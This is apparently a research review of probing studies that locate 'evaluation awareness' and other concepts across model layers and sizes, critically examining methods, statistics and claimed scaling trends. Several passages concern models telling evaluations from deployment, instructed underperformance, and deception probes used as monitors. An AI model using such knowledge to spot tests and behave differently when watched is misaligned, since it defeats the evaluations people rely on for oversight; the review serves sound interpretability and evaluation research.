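The test prompts come from the "stages oversight" part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark by Laine and colleagues that tests models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Of the 400 prompts, 200 are labelled as evaluation and 200 as deployment. One is a request for a lecture about the critical path method, a technique for planning projects.

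Layer 23 did best, with an AUROC of 0.816. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to separate the same prompts by length (0.584), by the number of special characters (0.598) and with a random direction (0.517). The probe detects more than length and punctuation. None of these baselines tests for vocabulary, though, and the researchers chose the best layer using the same 400 prompts on which they report its score.

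The paper also reports results for probes built from five other training sets. The four best probes all peaked at layer 23 or 24, but the weakest peaked at layer 71, with an AUROC of 0.642. In this one model, changing the training data could move the peak from a relative depth of 0.29 to 0.89.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the direction. When the model was told to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence saying it was in deployment recovered 83%.

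### The power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, 2025) applied this recipe to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, using the same training pairs and test prompts. For each model, they plotted how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5 against the number of parameters. This distance tended to increase with model size, a trend they describe as a power law that holds across four model families.

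There is little evidence that the trend is specifically a power law. Chaudhary and colleagues draw a smoothed trend line through the points but give no exponent or measure of fit. An AUROC can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5, so a rising power law would have to break down at some size. The four families supply ten models: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Llama 3.1, two of Phi-3 and one GPT-OSS model. Their stated total of 15 presumably includes Qwen2.5 models, which they left out of the main analysis. Even a single model's score depended on formatting. GPT-OSS-20B had a much higher peak with its default chat template (the markers that wrap a conversation before it enters the model) than with the two others they tried.

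They excluded Qwen2.5 because its results looked anomalous. AUROC did not rise with model size, and the best layers tended to be late. They suspected that the models had seen benchmark data during training, but the evidence they cited came from other benchmarks.

Their paper reports early peaks in large models. Qwen2.5-32B peaked at layer 2, and Gemma 3 27B, which they kept in the main analysis, peaked at layer 3. They treated the Gemma result as an outlier and suggested that the two families might share some feature of architecture or training.

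### Manek's measurements

Manek tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, the previously excluded family, along with three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. The training pairs, test prompts and scoring method were again the same. The probe reads the residual stream at the input to each layer, before attention.

In the results table, "implied layer" is the reported relative depth multiplied by the number of layers. The last column shows how often the model was right when asked directly whether a test prompt came from an evaluation or deployment.

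| Model | Layers | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of peak | Implied layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 0.711 | 0.330 | 7.9 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.791 | 0.960 | 26.9 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 0.792 | 0.970 | 34.9 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.690 | 0.560 | 15.7 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 0.754 | 0.021 | 1.0 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 0.730 | 0.031 | 2.0 | 0.588 |
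| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 0.756 | 0.885 | 23.0 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0.660 | 0.976 | 41.0 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 0.586 | 0.304 | 14.0 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.873 | 0.375 | 6.0 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.694 | 0.430 | 12.0 | 0.515 |

Strength does not rise with size in any of the three families. In Gemma 2 it falls with each increase in size, from 0.756 to 0.586. In Qwen2.5 it rises slightly, drops at 7B, then partly recovers. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, has the highest score.

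These differences are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. With 200 prompts in each class, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024, using a standard approximation. The drop from Qwen2.5 3B to 7B is about three standard errors of the difference, and the drop from Gemma 2 2B to 27B is more than four, even if we treat the models' errors as independent. This is good evidence against a smooth, universal increase, at least for this probe and these prompts. Manek's criticism that the earlier study had only one or two sizes per family is fair for Llama, Phi and GPT-OSS, but not for Gemma 3.

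The depth results are less orderly than the title suggests. Qwen2.5 0.5B peaks a third of the way through its layers, the next two sizes peak near the end, 7B peaks in the middle, and the two largest peak at the very beginning. The rank correlation between size and relative depth in these six models is −0.54. Randomly shuffling the six depths would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 30% of the time. In Gemma 2, the peak moves slightly later before it moves earlier. Manek treats Llama 3.2 as a contrast family because both its models peak in the middle and are too close in size to show a trend.

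The number of layers doesn't explain the pattern in Qwen2.5. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, yet their peaks are about 11 layers apart. If extra layers pushed the peak earlier, the 36-layer 3B model should peak before the 7B model, but it peaks well after. Sharing one matrix between input and output tokens doesn't alone explain the late peaks either. The 1.5B and 3B models, which peak late, both share a matrix, but so does the 0.5B model, which peaks a third of the way through its layers.

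### Contamination checks and behaviour

Manek tested whether the models had memorised the test prompts by giving each model the first 60% of each of 50 questions and comparing its continuation with the real one. The comparison used ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. All the models scored between 0.114 and 0.158, and Qwen scored no higher than the rest.

A further check used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Every model had a higher perplexity on 100 of the test prompts than on 100 comparison items from the same benchmark, by factors of 1.18 to 6.31. Memorisation would normally make perplexity lower on the test prompts. The perplexity result is weaker evidence than the overlap test, because a partly familiar text can still be harder to predict than an unfamiliar one, and Manek notes that some questions appear in both sets.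 Neither check can rule out that the models learned what evaluations generally look like from the many discussions of AI testing in their training data.

Behavioural accuracy has no consistent relationship with peak depth. Within Qwen2.5, the models with early peaks answered more accurately than the two with late peaks, which were at or slightly below chance. In Gemma 2, the 2B model had a late peak and the best accuracy of any model, at 0.770, while the 27B model had an earlier peak and was near chance. Llama 3.2 1B had the strongest probe but an accuracy of 0.508, and only 60% of its answers were in a usable format.

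Manek reports in the abstract that the probe signal is consistently stronger than the behaviour. Part of this gap arises because the probe is measured by AUROC and the behaviour by accuracy. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 classifies only about 68% of prompts correctly at the best threshold. By the same conversion, the AUROC of 0.660 for Gemma 2 9B corresponds to an accuracy of about 61%, the same as the model's accuracy when asked. Gemma 2 2B does better when asked than its probe does. The gap is still large after conversion for the 1.5B and 3B Qwen models and for Llama 3.2 1B.

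### What can a probe read at layer 1?

The strongest case for relocation is the 14B model, where the peak is at a relative depth of 0.021, or layer 1 of 48. Manek says that layer numbers start from 1 and that the probe reads the residual stream before attention. The peak is therefore at the input to the first layer, which is the bare token embedding, before any layer has processed the prompt.

We can work out what the probe direction would be there. Let e_A and e_B be the embeddings of the two answer letters, and suppose "A" is the affirming answer in n of the 203 pairs. The mean over affirming answers is

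(n·e_A + (203 − n)·e_B) / 203

and the mean over denying answers is the same with the letters swapped. The difference is

v = ((2n − 203) / 203) · (e_A − e_B)

The formula no longer depends on the questions. In these models, information about position enters through attention, so the embedding of "A" is the same wherever it occurs. If the letters were balanced, v would be zero. But 203 is odd, so one letter must be the affirming answer at least once more than the other. The method then rescales v to length 1, which turns even this tiny imbalance into a full-sized direction from one letter to the other. This direction reflects which letter was the affirming answer more often and contains no information about tests.

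A prompt's score would then be the average, over its tokens, of how far each token's embedding points towards one letter and away from the other, so word order would not affect it. Such a probe can still separate the two classes if they use different words. Suppose digits happen to score 0.1 and all other tokens 0. A maths problem of 20 tokens with four digits scores 0.02, and a chat request without digits scores 0. If the evaluation prompts contain more maths problems, this meaningless direction will have an AUROC well away from 0.5.

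The reported depths suggest, however, that the numbering really starts from zero. Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B have implied layers of 27 out of 28, 35 out of 36 and 41 out of 42. If we count from 1, three models in two families all peak exactly one layer before the last. If we count from 0, they all peak at the last layer the probe reads, which is a common place for a maximum when a curve is still rising. This is an inference from the numbers, and the code that Manek published alongside the paper should decide it. (The figure for Qwen2.5 7B doesn't correspond to a whole layer under either numbering, as 15/28 is 0.54 and 16/28 is 0.57.)

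If layers are counted from zero, the 14B peak is at the output of the first block and the 32B peak is at the output of the second. Some processing has taken place by then, so the argument above applies only in part. The two copies of each question are identical up to the answer letter, so the direction depends on what the model has computed about that letter. To represent "A" as the answer that affirms a test, the model has to connect "A" with "Yes" in the list of choices. This would ordinarily take two steps, with one layer marking "Yes" as the text of option A and a later layer retrieving it at the answer position. A single block is unlikely to complete both steps, so most of the direction after one block probably still reflects the letter itself.

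Anyone with the model's embedding table can easily check whether the early peak is mainly an effect of vocabulary by scoring the 400 prompts using e_A − e_B alone. If the AUROC is already close to 0.75 in the 14B model, then vocabulary is the main cause. If it is close to 0.5, the first block has added something worth identifying.

### Moving a peak without moving a concept

Some artefacts that can look like relocation don't apply here. The AUROCs are far below the ceiling, Manek uses a peak instead of an onset threshold, and an off-by-one error in the layer numbering is far too small to turn 0.97 into 0.02.

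The main difficulty is that the paper reports only the peak of each curve. The Qwen2.5 peaks fall into three groups, near the start, the middle and the end, instead of drifting gradually. That is what we would expect if every model had several humps of similar height and a different one happened to win each time. Suppose the 3B model had an AUROC of 0.74 in its first layers and 0.79 at the end, and the 14B model had 0.75 and 0.73. The peak would jump from one end of the model to the other, although the early signal had barely changed. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the reported results excludes them. A difference of 0.02 between two layers is less than one standard error of either score. (The layers share much of their error, so the uncertainty about the difference is smaller, but without the curves and the scores of individual prompts we can't say by how much.)

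Taking the maximum over many layers also inflates the result. The AUROC of 0.586 in Gemma 2 27B would be about three standard errors above chance for a single layer chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence as the highest of 46 layers. The evidence for earlier peaks in larger Gemma 2 models depends entirely on which layer has this weak maximum.

#### The sign of the score

Manek subtracts the deployment mean from the evaluation mean, so evaluation prompts should score higher along the resulting direction. But the AUROC calculation treats deployment as the positive class, so a probe that worked as intended would have an AUROC below 0.5. Taken literally, the peak of 0.79 means that deployment prompts score higher on the evaluation direction.

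Manek warns that the sign is unreliable, because the direction comes from answer tokens and the scores from whole prompts. He advises reading the AUROC as separability "up to polarity", which would make 0.2 as good as 0.8. Chaudhary and colleagues handle this by plotting the distance from 0.5. Manek defines the peak as the maximum AUROC across layers, but doesn't say whether values below 0.5 were flipped first. If they were not, a layer that separated the prompts very well with the sign reversed could be missed as the peak, and the reported depths could be wrong.

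#### Reading a different token

A later study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), illustrates how much the readout matters. It probed six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters using 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task but differ in framing, for example in an opening statement that the model is talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The study built and scored the probe at the last token, which avoids the mismatch in Manek's method. It then tested whether the probe could separate real user conversations from MASK, an honesty benchmark.

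The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. In Nemotron 49B, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and close to chance in later ones. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the same probe's scores over all the tokens of each prompt, the middle layers also separated the prompts, but in reverse order, with an AUROC of about 0.3. They found that whether the order was reversed depended on the benchmark. So the layers that appear to hold the signal depend on which tokens the probe is applied to, even within one model and on the same test.

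The study includes two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, so it could have tested the trend independently. It reports no shift with size, and it is unclear about where the peaks are. One appendix puts them at "middle-to-end depth" in the five models other than Nemotron, and another puts them at "early-to-middle depth" in the same models.

Training can also change such a profile. In both Olmo 3 models, the probe separated the prompts much better after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations. The direction changed too, with a cosine of 0.72 between the directions before and after this stage in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. The direction hardly changed after that. A comparison across sizes therefore has to use models from the same stage of training.

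#### One set of test prompts

All of Manek's scores come from the same 400 prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues used those prompts and the same training pairs, so the two studies are not independent evidence about evaluation awareness. Both found that Qwen2.5-32B peaks at layer 2, which suggests that the measurement is reproducible. This agreement doesn't show whether the probe detects awareness of a test or some difference in wording and format in these prompts. Heidari and colleagues cite a warning by Devbunova (2026) that prompt format can confound probes for evaluation awareness, and they acknowledge that their own test prompts differ in topic, style and length.

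### Recoverable or represented?

Manek suggests that smaller models may rely on local or surface cues that become linearly separable only after a lot of processing, while larger models encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, and make it available early. This is hard to reconcile with a peak after one or two blocks. Those layers have combined the least information from across the prompt, so we should expect surface cues to dominate there. Manek offers the idea cautiously and notes that only interventions such as patching or ablation could show whether a late peak means that the model computes the concept late or only makes it linearly readable late.

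Two versions of the abstract of *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* describe the effect of scale differently. The version in the paper says that scale changes "where it is most linearly recoverable in the network". The version on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that hosted the workshop, says that scale changes "where it is represented in the network". Only the paper's weaker wording describes what Manek measured, and the result is limited to the layer at which one particular probe scored highest on one set of prompts.

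Several findings hold despite that qualification. The layer that works best in Qwen2.5 3B is not the best layer in the 14B model under the same procedure, whatever the reason. Peak AUROC does not follow a common upward curve within these families. The probe peaks very early in Qwen2.5 14B and 32B and in Gemma 3 27B, but not in all large models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested with these training pairs and prompts in the work described here, the peak is at layer 23 of 80, about as deep in relative terms as in the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

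Manek's practical advice also holds, and the vocabulary explanation may support it. If a benchmark's wording is enough to separate it from ordinary requests in a model's first layers, making the tasks harder will not hide that they are tests. Benchmark designers would have to make the prompts read like real requests.

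## What happens to other concepts as models grow?

Evaluation awareness peaks irregularly, near the end of some models and near the start of others. Studies of other concepts also disagree. As models grow, a concept may become readable earlier in the network, stay at the same relative depth, gain a second peak, or shift with no clear trend. Few of these studies set out to measure changes in depth, so much of the evidence comes from layer curves and best-layer tables published for other purposes.

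### A plateau that larger models reach sooner

Jin and colleagues claimed in 2024 that larger models grasp concepts "earlier and better". For each of nine yes-or-no tasks, they trained logistic regression probes at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Some tasks were about facts, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan (Cities). Others were about emotion or tone, such as whether a film review is positive (IMDb). StrategyQA and Coinflip required reasoning. In Coinflip, several people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the question is whether it is still heads up.

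Let α_i be the accuracy at layer i, let β_i = α_i / α_(i−1) be its ratio to the accuracy one layer earlier, and let d be the number of layers. Jin and colleagues summarise each curve with two numbers:

Jumping point = min { i/d : β_i ≥ 1.1 }

Converging point = max { i/d : |β_i − 1| < 0.03 }

The jumping point is the first layer where accuracy rises by at least 10% over the previous layer. The converging point is supposed to mark where accuracy levels off, but the printed formula gives the last layer where accuracy changed by less than 3%. Most curves are nearly flat at the top of the model, so this will usually be the final layer. Gemma-2B would converge at 17/18 = 0.94 and Gemma-7B at 27/28 = 0.96 on almost any task. Yet the paper reports early converging points for several tasks and treats them as the start of a plateau. Changing "max" to "min" in the formula wouldn't help, because a curve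 can also be flat near the bottom, before it starts to rise. The intended converging point is presumably the first layer where accuracy changes by less than 3% both there and at every later layer.

Even with that correction, both numbers depend on strength. If the signal in the earlier ten-layer toy model instead stays at its maximum from layer 6 onwards, g is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the first five layers and 1.0 in the rest. With equal classes and a threshold halfway between their means, accuracy is Φ(a·g/2).

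| Strength | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Jumping point | Converging point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | none | layer 7 |
| a = 2 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 | layer 3 | layer 7 |
| a = 6 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.999 | layer 2 | layer 5 |

The signal has the same profile in every row. The strongest version converges two layers sooner because its accuracy reaches its ceiling. Jin and colleagues also found that the convergence point can move within a single model. Accuracy levelled off at a later layer when they put random letters in front of each question or rounded the weights of Gemma-2B to 8 bits.

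Jin and colleagues' main result is that larger models in a family tend to converge at a smaller relative depth on tasks where accuracy climbs steeply. On tasks where accuracy changes little, models of every size converge early. In the Qwen family, larger models instead converge later on Coinflip, and on IMDb the converging point rises and falls as size increases, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the models' different layer counts. They report similar exceptions in Gemma. Noise may contribute, since Coinflip has only 500 questions, of which their stated split leaves 100 for testing. At an accuracy of 0.6, a 3% relative change amounts to fewer than two questions.

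The appendix lists scores at a few fixed relative depths, and comparing the models' separations at those depths tests the trend without either summary. If the ratio between two models' separations were the same at every depth, that would suggest that only strength had changed. On Counterfact, a set of true and false factual statements, the AUROCs imply that Llama 2 13B has about 1.6 times the separation of the 7B model a quarter of the way up, but almost exactly the same separation halfway up, so the larger model's curve does rise sooner. In Gemma, the larger model has 1.1 times the separation of the smaller at a quarter of the depth and 1.4 times at 83%, so its advantage grows towards the end.

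Qwen 0.5B and 1.8B both have 24 layers, so layer count can't explain a difference between them. On Cities, the larger model is less accurate a quarter of the way through the layers (0.583 compared with 0.731) but more accurate halfway through (0.975 compared with 0.935). A change in strength alone can't make the two curves cross, so the models' profiles also differ in shape. However, accuracy doesn't always rise earlier in the larger model.

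### Stronger, in roughly the same place

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) provides the clearest example of concepts being encoded more strongly as models grow, without an obvious shift in where they are encoded. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion) the names of places, people, artworks and news events. They then trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activations at the last token of each name.

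The score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe explains. At every size, R² rises smoothly through roughly the first half of the layers and then levels off. What changes is the height of the curve. These are the scores at 60% of the depth in Llama 2:

| Model | Places worldwide | Places in New York City | Historical figures | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.881 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.564 |
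| 13B | 0.896 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.645 |
| 70B | 0.911 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.746 |

The halfway point is layer 16 in the 7B model, layer 20 in the 13B and layer 40 in the 70B. The plateau begins about halfway up in all three, which fits proportional stretching but not a fixed layer number. Gurnee and Tegmark show the curves but don't estimate where each one levels off, so a modest shift is still possible. The larger models' extra width matters less here than in most probing studies, because each dataset has about 20,000 to 40,000 entries and the scores come from held-out examples.

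The difficulty of a problem may behave in a similar way. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models for the difficulty ratings of maths and programming problems. They scored each probe by the rank correlation ρ between predicted and actual difficulty, and fitted a power law to the distance from a perfect score:

1 − ρ = C·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters and C is a constant. For programming problems from Codeforces, α was 0.066, so a model with ten times the parameters has a gap about 14% smaller. For competition maths (AMC), α was 0.045, so the same increase shrinks the gap by about 10%. The fit is loose. Model size accounts for 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap for AMC, and only 12% for GSM8K, whose difficulty ratings come from the success rates of language models instead of people.

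Lugoloobi and Russell list the best layer only for the three highest-scoring probes on each dataset, but these include models of different sizes. On Codeforces, the best layer is 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (a relative depth of 0.50) and 42 of 80 in the 70B version (0.53). On GSM8K, it is 15 of 32 in a maths-tuned version of the 8B model (0.47) and 35 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (0.44). In both pairs, the relative depth stays about the same although the layer number more than doubles.

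Switching model families moves the best layer much further. For the same concept on AMC, the best layer is 38 (relative depth 0.48) in a 70B model based on Llama, but 61 (0.76) and 74 (0.93) in two 72B Qwen2.5 models. All three models have 80 layers.

Smaller and larger models encode personality traits at the same relative depth and with nearly the same strength. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) used the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, each tied to one of five broad traits such as extraversion. They used probes to identify the trait from the activations at the last token, and compared smaller and larger instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose sharply to a high level by a relative depth of about 0.2 and stayed there, and the curves for the two sizes were nearly the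 same.

This comparison could miss a small shift. A relative depth of 0.2 is about layer 7 of 36 in Qwen2.5 3B and layer 6 of 28 in the 7B. To tell whether the plateau stays at the same layer number or the same relative depth, a study would have to locate it to within one layer. That is difficult with 60 statements, because a single error changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The task may also be easy to solve from shared vocabulary. The questionnaire divides its five traits into 15 facets, with four statements per facet on average. Harada and Hamada test each statement with a probe trained on the other 59, so the training set usually includes three statements about the same facet.

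The same traits show a different pattern across layers when measured by individual MLP units instead of probes. In Llama 3 8B, Harada and Hamada found that units responding selectively to one trait were most common in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. The first band begins at about the depth where the probes level off, and the second is well beyond it.

### One peak or two

In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) found that the curve of prediction performance across layers had a different shape in the larger of two models. He compared Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has 80, using very short texts such as "A church and organ". For each layer, he trained classifiers or regressions to predict a property of the text from three sources: the residual stream entering the layer, the attention output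 and the MLP output.

Some tests concerned the relation between two items, such as whether people consider a church and an organ related, how likely a tractor is to be on a farm, or whether a given animal would eat a given food. In the small model, the signal for these relations peaked once, at layers 8 to 12. In the large model, it peaked at layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33. Analogies between four items showed the same double peak.

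| Model | Layers | Peak for two-item relations | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, first peak | 80 | 12–16 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, second peak | 80 | 25–33 | 0.31–0.41 |

The second peak is at almost the same relative depth as the small model's only peak. The first is much earlier in relative depth but only a few layers later in absolute depth. Relations therefore appear to move towards the input as models grow if we track the first peak, but to stay at the same relative depth if we track the second. The Pythia depth trend depended on the choice of site in the same way.

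Bogdan suggests two speculative explanations for the dip. The model may process short-range meaning first and then combine it with the wider context in a second, overlapping hierarchy. Or it may use information about the whole text to update what it computed at the first peak. A further experiment gives some support to the idea that wider context plays a role. When about 100 words of filler followed the original text, and the probe read the last word of the filler, the signal became stronger over the layers where it had dipped in the short texts. It peaked around layer 35 in the residual stream.

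The double peak is clearest in the outputs of attention and the MLPs. It would be less visible to a monitor that reads the residual stream, because the stream carries earlier contributions forward. In the second half of the large model, the signal in attention outputs also alternates between stronger and weaker from one layer to the next, so noise can shift a peak in those outputs by a layer.

Bogdan calls the double peak an emergent property of scaling, but the two models differ in more than size. The 3B is a base model, while the 70B is instruction-tuned, and they come from different Llama releases. The single-author study compares only these two models, and its relatedness test uses only 60 word pairs. Running the same texts through the instruction-tuned 3B model would show whether post-training alone can produce the second peak, and running them through the 8B model would show whether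 the peak appears gradually.

### Peaks with no stable place

In other studies, the best layer varies so much that it is hard to call the result a shift. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations, which in their experiment were wrong answers to trivia questions. They gave seven models 500 questions and probed the activations just before each model began its answer.

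| Model | Layers | Questions answered correctly | AUROC before the answer | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 12 | 13% | 0.619 | 0.09 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 10% | 0.481 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 21% | 0.631 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 33% | 0.663 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 48 | 29% | 0.658 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 44% | 0.603 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 64% | 0.630 | 0.85 |

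Roy and colleagues say that the best layer varies systematically with scale and architecture. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between size and the best layer's relative depth is 0.64, but shuffling the depths at random would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 14% of the time. The evidence within model families is even weaker. The best layer moves later from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL, but in the four Pythia models its relative depth goes from 0.45 to 0.00, 0.47 and 0.25. The deepest best layer is in Qwen2.5-7B, the only Qwen model in the study and the only model with instruction training.

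All of these signals are weak. Pythia-160M answered only 48 questions correctly, so its probe's AUROC of 0.481 has a standard error of about 0.04. That score is no better than guessing, so the location of the probe's best layer means nothing. The result for Pythia-410M is also doubtful. Roy and colleagues report that its best layer is the embedding layer, but warn that this could be an error in extracting the activations. If every prompt ends with the same token, as question prompts often do, a probe on that token's embedding can't do better than guessing.

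Comparing sizes is harder for this concept than for most, because the labels depend on the model. GPT-2 Small gets 13% of the questions right and Qwen2.5-7B gets 64%, so the same question can be a positive example for one model and a negative example for the other. The questions the larger model gets wrong are probably also harder. A change in the best layer could therefore come from the change in examples.

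Strong signals can be just as hard to locate. Kumar (2026) found this in four sizes of Gemma 3 in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and one for false answers. Probes on the last token of the response distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size. Kumar then estimated the peak layer with a bootstrap and, in a separate comparison, picked the best layer after excluding the first 30% of the network, where the system prompt might have too much influence.

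| Model | Layers | Bootstrap peak | 95% interval | Best layer after the first 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 0.50 | 0.27–0.96 | 0.31 |
| 4B | 34 | 0.18 | 0.03–0.94 | 0.97 |
| 12B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.38–0.98 | 0.48 |
| 27B | 62 | 0.42 | 0.15–0.98 | 0.44 |

The two methods place the 4B model's peak at opposite ends of the network. In the 1B model, the best layer is the first one the 30% rule allows. Kumar also compares the results with those of Boxo and colleagues (2025), who worked with Qwen models and suggested that deception probes perform best about two-thirds of the way up. All four intervals are compatible with that suggestion, but they are so wide that almost any depth would be.

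It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions. In the two models Kumar checked, 4B and 27B, the probes scored these examples about as well as the successful lies, so they may only detect which system prompt the model received.

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, probed three versions of GPT-2 for the kind of task in a prompt, such as arithmetic or sentiment. Accuracy peaked at the top of all three models, so the peak's relative depth didn't shift with size. The paper reports an earlier peak for the smallest model, distilgpt2, in what it calls the middle layers (around 5 and 6), but distilgpt2 has only six layers. The test is small and synthetic, and final-layer accuracy doesn't rise steadily with size (67%,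 60% and 73%).

### Does the kind of concept explain more than size?

Perhaps the studies disagree because they measured different kinds of concept. A property that is evident from the words themselves could be readable in early layers at any model size. A relation becomes readable only after attention has combined information about the related items. Information about the model's own answer might become readable in even later layers.

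The first two of these expectations have good support within single models. In Bogdan's 3B model, features of a single object, such as whether it is edible, peak at layers 2 to 7, relations at layers 8 to 12, and four-item analogies at layers 10 to 15. As a fraction of the model's depth, the peak moves from 0.07–0.25 for objects to 0.36–0.54 for analogies. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the depth at which a probe can separate true from false statements also depends on whether the answer requires only recalling a fact or several steps of reasoning.

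An early peak may also reflect a simpler property than the one the researchers meant to measure. In the same study, probes in early layers mostly detected whether a statement was affirmative or negated, and a more general truth direction became dominant in the middle layers. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some components of emotion occasionally peaked in very early layers, but that probes trained on those layers did poorly on later layers. The study suggests that the early probes relied on wording or sentence length. This is plausible, but poor transfer alone doesn't prove it, because a concept's direction can change between layers even when the concept stays the same.

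The evidence for the third expectation is weaker. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) probed for the answer, "True" or "False", that a model was about to give. The answer was easiest to read around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B (relative depths of 0.44 and 0.50). These are middle layers, no later than the plateau for places and dates. But Harada and Hamada cite work that locates the personality a model adopts in its own responses in middle-to-upper layers, later than where their own probes detect a trait in a questionnaire. Together with the scattered results for hallucination, these findings suggest that "about the model's own output" is too broad a category to have a typical depth.

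Emotion is a useful check, since several studies have probed it in different models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal is most pronounced in the middle layers across families and sizes, and that in Llama 3.2 1B it peaks by layer 10 of 16. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tested five depths and got the best result halfway up in Llama 3.2 3B but three-quarters of the way up in Qwen3-4B. The concept and procedure were the same and the models were similar in size, so the difference must come from something else that separates the two families. (With only five depths, the real peaks could be closer together.)

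The part of the layer that researchers probe can matter as much as model size. In the six models tested in *Whether, Not Which* (2026), emotion detection peaked at relative depths of 0.43 to 0.75 in the attention outputs and 0.43 to 0.97 in the MLP outputs. The peak AUROC was at least 0.998 in every case, so some of this spread may be noise among near-perfect scores.

The kind of concept is therefore a better guide than parameter count to where a signal will be in a particular model, though model family matters too. It is less useful for predicting whether the signal will move in a larger model. Places, personality traits and problem difficulty are quite different concepts, but all three stay at about the same relative depth in the available comparisons. Harada and Hamada explain differences in strength by suggesting that larger models memorise more facts, which would help with coordinates,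 while personality traits depend on common vocabulary that small models already know. The results for places fit this idea, since the 70B model's largest relative gain is for New York City, where many of the entries are obscure.

The choice of measure explains more of the disagreement about movement than the type of concept does. The claim that concepts move earlier rests mainly on the converging point, which can come at an earlier layer when a concept is encoded more strongly. The most erratic results come from probes with accuracy near chance or near perfect, where the location of the maximum is mostly noise. When accuracy rises broadly and then levels off, the plateau tends to begin at the same relative depth in models of different sizes. To test whether concept type matters, a study would need to measure a word-level property, a relation and a fact about the model's own answer in every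 size of one model family, and publish all the curves. Jin and colleagues come closest, but their fact, emotion and reasoning tasks also differ in difficulty, so concept type and strength change together.

The table shows the direction of any shift in relative depth as model size increases.

| Study | Concept | Models | Measure of depth | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Facts, emotion and reasoning (nine tasks) | Gemma 2B–7B, Llama 2 7B–13B, Qwen 0.5B–14B | Converging point | Sooner on steep tasks; later on Coinflip and irregular on IMDb in Qwen | Earlier, with exceptions |
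| Gurnee and Tegmark | Places and dates | Llama 2 7B–70B, Pythia 160M–6.9B | Start of plateau | About 0.5 at every size | None visible |
| Harada and Hamada | Personality traits in questionnaire items | Three pairs, 2B–8B | Start of plateau | About 0.2 at both sizes | None visible |
| Lugoloobi and Russell | Difficulty of programming problems | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B Instruct | Best layer | 0.50 and 0.53 | None, in one pair |
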